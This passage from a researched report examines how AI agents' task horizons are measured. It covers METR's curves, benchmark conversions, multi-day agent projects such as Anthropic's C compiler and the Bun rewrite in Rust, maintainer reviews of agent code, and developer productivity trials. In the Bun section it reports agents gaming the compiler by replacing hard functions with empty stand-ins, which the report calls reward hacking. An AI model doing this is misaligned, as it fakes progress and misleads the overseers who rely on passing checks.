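Neither number sensibly summarizes what the models can do, because the success rate changes so gradually between the two extremes that a single cut-off is almost arbitrary. The curve from Mertens and colleagues also falls well short of METR's minimum: doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by about 8%, when METR requires 28%. Even in personal care and service, the job family with the steepest curve, the increase is 12%. In about half of the 22 job families, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success.

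The flat curve also distorts the doubling time. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's long-run trend. But on such a flat curve, raising the success rate from 60% to 62% doubles that length. With METR's average slope, the rate would have to rise from 60% to 73%.

Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. In the second quarter of 2024, leading models gave usable answers to about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 that share was more than 70%. At that pace, success rates on most of the tasks would reach 88–97% by 2030. They consider this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

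If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, as it does on METR's tasks, a model can quickly go from nearly always failing at a given kind of work to nearly always succeeding. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. Their own data look more like a rising tide, in which newer models do somewhat better on tasks of every length. With a rising tide, workers would have more warning, but there would be fewer kinds of text-based work that models can't do.

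The reason the two curves differ so much is less clear. Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, but the slope hardly changed. They also considered errors in the workers' time estimates, which would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. They think the kind of task matters more, because METR's problems have definite answers and most office tasks don't.

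The subject alone can't explain the flat curve, since the curve for computer and mathematical jobs was almost as flat as the overall one. The format of the study may matter more. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and models had to answer in no more than 700 words. A report may take an office worker a week mainly because they have to find the figures, talk to colleagues and correct several drafts. Putting the figures in the prompt removes much of that work. Disagreement among raters would flatten the curve further, because some good answers would fail and some bad ones would pass at every task length.

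The study therefore shows that human time can be a poor guide to how well AI will do on a task, even when the tasks come from real occupations. Nguyen and Fithian list a clear link between human time and success as one of the conditions for a meaningful horizon. The study doesn't show that AI can take over week-long projects more than half the time.

### Turning other scores into hours

Measuring horizons is slow and expensive, so people often estimate them from existing results. The creator of WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems, could not afford to time people and had four language models guess how long a typical AI researcher would need. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that the 50% horizon grew from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months.

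The four models' guesses sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator also estimated times for three of the problems before seeing the guesses. These estimates were a third as long as the models' for modest scores and an eighth as long for nearly perfect ones. Adjusting all the times to match shortens the horizons by a factor of three to eight, but lengthens the doubling time only to 5.7 months.

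Even perfect times might not show how hard a task is for an AI. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when the target score was very high than when it was modest. A person may take as long to come up with a clever idea that is quick to program as to write a long stretch of routine code, but the routine code is probably much easier for an AI.

Other conversions start from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The score has no unit, but Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon. Anyone can fit a line through the models that have both an index score and a METR horizon, and use it to estimate the horizon of a model that METR hasn't tested. The critics mentioned in the opening section used this kind of conversion to compare METR-style figures with company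 data.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, fits a line to Anthropic's own version of the index. The line accounts for over 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% horizon. It predicts 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though the Mythos Preview prediction extends the line beyond the range in which anyone had checked it. METR's later estimate for Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is compatible with the prediction but can't confirm it, because 40.3 hours is longer than any task in TH1.1.

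An early estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how fragile these conversions can be. In February 2026, before METR had published its result, a forecaster added four benchmarks to Epoch AI's index and fitted the line to eight models. Opus 4.6 came out far ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, largely because of one high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did very well on ARC-AGI-2. Including it made the puzzles count as easier, and Opus 4.6 fell slightly behind GPT-5.3 Codex even though neither model had been retested.

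A conversion also can't independently support METR's trend, because it uses METR's horizons to turn the index into hours. Even agreement between the two trends may be weaker evidence than it looks. Lewis (2026), in *General Capability and Capabilities Generally Have No Good Y-Axis*, suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the index and METR's horizons could come from a shared flaw. Companies develop their models with benchmarks in mind, so scores can rise together without an equal gain in general ability.

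### Level and growth rate

Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test of whether the level carries over, because three teams have estimated its 50% horizon on different tasks.

| Tasks | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's TH1.1, mostly software | About 12 hours | 4.3 months since 2023 |
| Lyptus Research's security tasks | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| WeirdML, times guessed by language models | 38 hours | 4.8 months since 2023 |
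| WeirdML, adjusted to its creator's estimates | About 5 to 13 hours | 5.7 months since 2023 |

The horizons differ by a factor of almost 13, but the doubling times differ by only about a third. This is partly because errors in the human times affect the doubling time only if they grow with task length. A strict token limit would also leave the doubling time unchanged if it shortened every model's horizon by the same proportion.

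A doubling time of a few months is therefore fairly well supported for computer work that a program can check. Kinniment and colleagues have since found a doubling time of 3.6 months for software tasks. But these studies test many of the same models, from companies that train heavily on checkable tasks, so they can't show that other work follows the same trend. Driving didn't follow it, and a doubling time means little for the office tasks.

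The length of the horizon has to be measured separately for each kind of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. How long a field would take to reach software's present level depends on its growth rate. A field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's would get there in a little over two years if its horizon doubled every four months, but would need 11 years at the pace METR found for Tesla's driving system.

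## Multi-day runs announced by developers: a C compiler, a browser and a rewritten code base

In late 2025, AI companies began to advertise how long their models could keep working. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, it said it had seen the model stay focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. In November, OpenAI said its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. According to OpenAI, the model can keep going because it condenses the record of its earlier work when it runs out of room for more text.

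Both figures are run times, so they can't be compared with METR's 50% horizon for Sonnet 4.5, which was about two hours. Neither announcement gave the number of attempts, the share that succeeded or how long a person would have taken.

In 2026, developers began to back up such claims with whole programs. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes two weeks of work by agents at Anthropic on a compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a web browser that agents wrote at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. These projects are better evidence than a run time alone because outsiders can run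 the programs and read the code.

| | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2026 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Run time | Two weeks | Close to a week | 11 days |
| Agents at once | 16 | Hundreds | Up to 64 |
| Size of the result | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | About 780,000 lines |
| Cost of the AI | Just under $20,000 | Not given | About $165,000 |
| Estimated human time | None given in hours | "Months" for a team, said of such projects in general | Three engineers for about a year, according to Sumner |
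| Human help | Designing tests and the agents' working environment | Designing and revising how agents worked together | Planning, monitoring and changing the agents' instructions |
| Something to check against | Test suites and an existing compiler | Public web standards, but no test results reported | The old program and its full test suite |
| Failures disclosed | Earlier models' attempts and remaining faults | Two failed ways of organising the agents | Several false starts and 19 new bugs |
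| Outside inspection | A compiler expert read the code | A developer built and ran it | Outside users ran it, and a developer confirmed its use in Claude Code |

### The C compiler

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the same code. Each agent started with no memory of earlier sessions. It read the notes other agents had left, claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work and merged it with the other agents' work. A loop then started a new session. There were nearly 2,000 sessions, so even if all 16 agents worked around the clock for two weeks, the average session lasted less than three hours. No single agent worked on the project for two weeks, so its continuity depended on the notes and the tests.

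The finished compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families, and large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used, including a difficult one from GCC, the standard open-source compiler. The agents had no internet access, but the model's training data presumably included a great deal about compilers.

Carlini left the programming to the agents and worked mostly on the environment around them, including finding good test suites, watching for repeated mistakes and writing new tests to catch them. Near the end, agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up stricter automatic checks on each change. This work makes the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) a fair qualification.

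Carlini's biggest intervention came when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test or small program. The kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's repairs. To fix this, Carlini compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled those files correctly. If it didn't, the agent could switch some of them back to GCC and try again. Halving the suspect files each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten tries. Because each agent had a different selection, they could again work on different bugs.

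This method needs a working compiler, such as GCC, to compare with, and a team writing the first compiler for a new language would not have one.

The project's success is also debatable, and Opus 4.6 would have failed if judged strictly against the original request. Carlini had asked for an optimizing compiler, with no dependencies, that could compile Linux. On ordinary PC processors, the result still needs GCC to produce a small piece of code that starts Linux, because its own version came to over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. The programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimization switched off.

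Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but didn't fully succeed, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. According to the post, Carlini had set the same project for the whole Claude 4 series. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. These results are evidence of progress between models, but they don't show how often Opus 4.6 would get as far if Carlini restarted the project from nothing.

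Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Lattner was generally impressed and compared it to a competent textbook implementation. Lattner also thinks that design and long-term maintenance become more important as AI does more of the programming. By late July, nobody had changed the compiler's public code for months, according to Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*.

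### The browser

Lin's post gives far fewer results than Carlini's. Lin reports more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files and says the agents used "trillions of tokens", but doesn't say how much of the web the browser can display correctly, how many standard tests it passes or what it cost. Willison (2026) later interviewed Lin and described thousands of parallel agents, whereas Lin's post mentioned hundreds.

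Most of the post is about getting agents to work together. At first, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, with locks to stop two agents from taking the same task. Agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, so work continued for long periods without progress.

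The version that worked had planners, which looked through the code and created tasks, and workers, which each did one task and ignored the rest. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. Lin still found that the system needed regular fresh starts to stop it from drifting and that some agents ran far too long, so a long run time can indicate a problem as well as an ability to keep working.

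Outsiders had trouble building the browser at first, because Cursor had published the code without build instructions and the project's automatic checks were failing. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison got the browser to run. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a reprint of Willison's post about the project, reports that Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus sign floated near one of them, and the name on the browser's tab was garbled.

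Willison had recently predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and wondered whether that date was three years too late. But a program that displays some pages recognisably is far from a full browser. The biggest gap in Cursor's evidence is the lack of results from the existing test suites for web standards, which Willison had called "the cheat code" for such a project. Lockwood found that the browser's code, too, had gone months without a change.

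The post also mentions two projects on Cursor's own products. In one, agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automatic checks but, in Lin's words, "still needs careful review". In the other, an agent made video rendering 25 times faster. This project changed fewer lines but had met a higher standard, since Cursor had decided to use the code and had already merged it.

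### Bun in 11 days

Bun had over 22 million downloads a month, and its developers kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Many of these came from mistakes that Rust's compiler rejects. Sumner, who created Bun, had ruled out a rewrite by hand because the team couldn't pause bug fixes and new features for a year. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is an Anthropic employee writing about an Anthropic model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

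Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide for the other agents. Agents translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial and then the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

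None of the Rust code worked at first. After the agents had resolved circular dependencies between parts of the program, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner divided among 64 agents. Once the code compiled, the agents began on the tests. Bun's team had written these in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one version of Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

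Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the main translation, agents were undoing each other's work with commands that affected all the files, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, agents told to get the code to compile did so by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, which is reward hacking with the compiler as the scorer. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

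Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and a manual check had confirmed that none were being skipped. The port still introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. In one case, an agent had temporarily set a size to 64 instead of 2,048 and noted this in a comment. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

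In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, questions whether passing the tests was enough. He points out that the same tests had missed all the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig. Kelley has an obvious interest in the matter and had fallen out with Sumner, but this objection is sound. Passing the tests shows only that the new program behaves like the old one in the cases they cover. The 19 bugs were in behaviour that the tests didn't cover or didn't check closely enough. But Kelley goes too far in calling the code unreviewed, since agents reviewed every change and Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original.

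Kelley also objects that some of the improvements credited to Rust had little to do with it. Sumner's own numbers partly support this. Bun's program file on Linux shrank from 88 to 70 megabytes, but the initial rewrite accounted for only 6.8 of those 18 megabytes, and later work to reduce the file's size accounted for the rest.

### From merged code to a release

Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. It started 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner reports that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked the switch independently by searching the installed Claude Code program, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. Prisma, a database company, launched a test version of a service on the Rust version. Few AI-written programs of this size have had such a demanding trial, although the biggest user belongs to the company that made the model.

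Ordinary Bun users waited 14 weeks after the merge for a stable version, which *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced on 20 August. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists a series of missed release dates, starting with 7 July. The port doesn't account for the whole wait, because the release also included many new features and, by the team's count, fixes for more than 2,900 issues. But anyone planning a similar project should allow for months of further work after the merge. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, reported another 166 fixed issues in October.

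The $165,000 covers only the AI's work before the merge, at list prices. Lockwood notes that it seems to leave out the servers that ran the tests. Lockwood calculates that if the work had continued to cost $10,000 a day, the total would have approached $800,000 by late July. That daily rate is a guess, but the work clearly hadn't stopped. Between 9 and 27 July, the number of proposed changes from Bun's automated account that had been neither merged nor closed rose from 1,277 to 2,475.

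### GitHub's Copilot port

GitHub carried out a similar translation more cautiously, moving the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). The port took about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in tokens, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026).

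Toub's team replaced the program piece by piece in 128 changes, whereas Sumner had replaced everything at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that new and old code ran side by side and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. The 14.5 weeks therefore measure the length of the project rather than how long an agent ran unattended.

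GitHub promoted the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and wrote the code that connects the new runtime to other programs. If Toub worked on it full time, he alone put in about 580 hours of expert labour, which the token bill doesn't include. No one read all of the new code. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new version runs three to six times as fast as the old one in the standard setup.

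*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that the port would have taken a whole team a year or two without agents. Converting this into hours would require knowing the size of the team. Like Sumner's figure, it is an estimate made after the fact by the person who led the project.

### Why these successes have no success rate

Calculating a success rate requires a count of failures, and companies have little reason to announce failed projects. During the Bun port, Sumner said there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", as quoted in devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. At that point the port already passed 99.8% of the tests. If Sumner had thrown it out, there would probably have been no detailed report two months later, and Bun would not appear in lists of AI-assisted rewrites such as *The Codebase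 Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). That list also includes Shopify, X and Discord, but no company that abandoned a rewrite.

Suppose that agents succeed at a certain kind of project only 5% of the time, and that 20 teams each try one. The chance that at least one team succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The public would then quite likely hear of one impressive success and none of the 19 or so failures. Even without any selection, a single success is weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds, because an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a one in 20 chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

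It is also unclear what would count as a failed attempt. When the Bun agents filled the code with empty functions, Sumner changed their instructions and carried on. METR would have counted a submission like that as a failure, but Sumner's account treats it as a false start. Carlini did much the same with the Linux kernel. This is a sensible way to run a project, but it makes the outcome depend on the supervisor as well as the agents. A less expert supervisor might have missed the problem or given up.

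### The advantage of a ready-made checker

A translation like Bun's suits agents particularly well because the old program defines almost everything the new one should do. Tests then break the remaining work into a list of failures, and an agent can pick one, try a fix and check whether it worked without asking anyone. Many agents can also work at once if the failures are separate, which is why Carlini's agents got stuck when they reached a task that the tests didn't divide up.

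Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that repeating Sumner's result requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. Gergely also quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds Fable best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions".

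Many software projects don't meet the condition about tests. A company that wants a new product has no old version to copy, and deciding what the product should do is often much of the work. Even an old program may have too few tests to show whether a translation is faithful. Writing them first takes time, and Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year doesn't include that time because Bun already had tests. The tests would also have helped people doing the port by hand, but agents depend on them more because nobody can read a million lines of changes in 11 days.

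### Whether horizons understate this kind of work

These projects may also be evidence that measured horizons are too low. In March 2026, when METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, Cotra wrote that agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. The compiler, a browser and a port of a large computer game were among Cotra's examples of projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a simple reading of METR's figures would suggest. Cotra added that METR's tasks are less precisely specified.

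The compiler alone is weak evidence for this. METR's corrected curve for Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.6. If the compiler would take one person 500 hours, or three working months, the curve gives a success rate of

p = 1/(1 + (500/12)^0.6) ≈ 0.10

One partial success in ten attempts would fit that prediction. But the calculation extends the curve far beyond METR's longest tasks, and with a slope of 1 the predicted rate would be only about 2%, so the result can't rule out a longer horizon either.

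The Bun rewrite's success is harder to explain as luck. Three engineers working for a year would spend about 6,000 hours. Even for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, METR's formula predicts a success rate below 1% with a slope of 1, and about 5% with a slope of 0.6. GitHub's port of a similar size also worked. Selection could explain part of these successes, but it seems more likely that such translations are much easier for agents than the total human time suggests.

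Dividing the work helps to explain why. The 6,000 hours come to about four hours for each of Bun's 1,448 files, well within the horizon of the best models in 2026. Much of the port was therefore closer to the divisible work that METR doesn't count as one long task than to a single chain of reasoning. It wasn't completely divisible, because the files depended on each other. The agents had to make them work together, using Sumner's overall plan and tests that showed where they didn't.

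METR also measures its horizons with agents that have no expert to correct them, and usually on a budget far below $165,000. Some of the difference therefore comes from the expert help, the money and the number of agents rather than the kind of task. To separate these effects, testers would have to give agents many programs to rebuild, repeat each attempt under the same conditions and publish the failures. Independent testers have since begun to do this.

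## When maintainers review code that passed the tests

The Bun port passed every test before Sumner merged it, yet it introduced 19 bugs that the tests had missed. Most software changes are far smaller than a port, but projects still require more of them than passing the tests. In an established open-source project, a maintainer reads a programmer's change and, if satisfied, merges it into the official code. A change can pass every test and still fail this review because it has no documentation, duplicates existing code, or doesn't fix the problem.

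### Eighteen issues in two projects

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares the two standards on 18 real issues. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet received each project as it was before the maintainer's change. METR had chosen issues for which the maintainer had also written tests, and it ran those tests on the agent's code without showing them to the agent. The code passed all the tests in 38% of runs (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the maintainer's own solution on GitHub.

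METR's researchers then reviewed one run for each of 15 issues. Four of the runs had passed the tests, but the researchers judged that none had produced code that could be merged as it was.

| Fault | Share of the 11 changes that failed the tests | Share of the 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
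| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of the five faults. Apart from errors in the main function, the faults were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. In this tiny sample, passing the tests indicated almost nothing about the rest of the work.

In one case, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, which can consist of several characters. Its version behaved just like the maintainer's. But the agent wrote its own code to count characters when the library already had a function for that, added unnecessary checks, and left the tests and documentation incomplete. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

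METR's staff estimated that repairs would take an average of 26 minutes for changes that had passed the tests and 42 minutes for all 15 changes. Repairing a change that passed would take about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the original work. These are rough guesses. The staff compared the agent's code with the maintainer's and had not written either.

The 38% is close to the 43% that the formula predicts for a 1.3-hour task, using METR's 59-minute time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a slope of 1. That is a little surprising, because the 1.3 hours are maintainers' time, and contractors took at least five times as long in the small experiment on METR's own code. If contractors were five times slower here too, the formula would predict only 13%. The stdlib-js issues may have been unusually easy for an outsider to follow, since two that METR prints in full link to a similar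 function the agent could imitate.

Large projects like these also have much stricter rules on tests, documentation and style than most software projects. METR spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions, and more specific instructions might have prevented some of the faults.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

Seven months later, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers to review code: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of bug reports that METR had used to check its first time horizons.

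The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes addressed 95 issues, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. They were also much smaller than the ones in the August study. The original human repairs changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in August.

METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change. It also gave them 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They were reviewing old issues without the automatic checks they normally use. On average, they rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements were probably about final details.

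To allow for this strictness, METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have declined to merge about half of the changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, success rates were 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest.

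Two of METR's rules favoured the agents. Maintainers ignored missing tests, and METR deleted leftover debugging files before the review. Imperfect blinding may have favoured the human changes, because maintainers could have recognised a change their project had already merged or noticed habits typical of AI-written code. If so, the true gap is smaller than the measured one.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't properly fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its changes that didn't properly fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 replaced many failures with changes that had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved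 code quality. GPT-5 wrote clearly worse code by this standard than the Anthropic models.

Whether the gap is growing is much less certain. The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be growing, stable or shrinking.

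### From 50 minutes to 8

METR also calculated each model's 50% horizon twice, counting either a pass on the tests or a maintainer's approval as success.

| Model | 50% horizon, judged by tests | 50% horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
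| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The ratio between the two columns is more reliable than the minutes in either one, because two problems with the minutes affect both columns in similar ways. SWE-bench's time labels are coarse and, as METR's 2025 check suggested, probably too short for easy tasks. The benchmark also has so few very short or very long tasks that METR had to extend some curves well beyond the data.

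Part of the drop may come from the strictness of the reviewers. METR describes fitting these curves to the maintainers' decisions and doesn't mention adjusting them for the 68%. Without an adjustment, a model that wrote code as good as the original human changes would succeed only 68% of the time. Half the human rate is 34%, and with a slope of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would reach that rate at

t = 8 × (1/0.34 − 1) ≈ 16 minutes

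On this rough calculation, the maintainers' standard shortens the horizon by a factor of three instead of six. A flatter curve would reduce the difference further.

METR's main caveat is that the agents had only one chance to submit each change, whereas human programmers usually get comments from a reviewer, revise their work and submit it again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The eight-minute figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies to work a maintainer could accept without sending it back. The study doesn't show how many rounds of comments would have closed the gap, or how much time they would have taken maintainers.

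Dividing by six is also not a valid correction for a newer model's horizon. TH2's tasks are much longer than these repairs, and the models that reach a horizon of a work week on them came out about a year after Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap could be smaller for a model that programs better, or larger on a project with more decisions to get wrong.

### Whether AI saves developers time

METR's August study took its issues from an earlier trial. In that trial, experienced programmers seemed to work more slowly when they could use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the model had a time horizon of about an hour.

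Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers as they worked on 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They listed the issues they planned to work on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, its use was optional, and the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

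The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means AI saves time. S was +19%, so tasks took longer with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts of how long each task would take.

Those developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of time saved by AI when nobody has timed the same kind of work without it.

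Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The evidence is weak because it rests on small subsets of an already small trial. The result also applies only to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code exceptionally well.

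### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the original trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
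| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than measured. Developers had become so used to AI that some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. One left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

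Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to one hour and makes no difference to the others, reducing the total from 40 hours to 31. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, so they struggled to report how long each task had taken.

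METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. That would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but would probably make recruiting even harder.

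### Why a long horizon may save little time

A time horizon describes an agent working alone, whereas the time AI saves also depends on the person using it. Someone has to write the request, read the result and decide whether to trust it. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a person would need time T to do a task alone, and that requesting and checking the agent's work takes time r. With probability p, the work is usable. Otherwise, the person throws it away and does the task by hand. The average saving is

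pT − r

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a one-half probability (p) of succeeding at a task that takes a person an hour. If making the request and checking the result take 20 minutes in total, using the agent saves ten minutes on average. If they take 40 minutes, using an agent with the same horizon adds ten minutes on average.

The time saved also depends on how quickly the person delegating the task could do it themselves. A maintainer who could do the same task in 10 minutes would lose 15 minutes on average by giving it to the agent, even if checking took only 20 minutes. This helps explain how the same models could complete hour-long tasks for METR and still slow down experts working on their own code.

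The model understates the benefit of using an agent in one respect, because people often repair faulty work instead of throwing it away. METR estimated in August 2025 that repairing the agent's change took 42 minutes on average, while maintainers had needed 78 minutes to do the work themselves. A maintainer would have saved time if instructing the agent and reading its code took less than 36 minutes. The model also counts only the time for one task. A person who does other work while several agents run may get much more done in a day without finishing any single task sooner.

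Conversely, AI with a short horizon can save a lot of time if people give it small steps and can check them at a glance.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

METR's maintainers found the tests in SWE-bench Verified too lenient, while OpenAI, which had created the benchmark in 2024, found many of them too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February.

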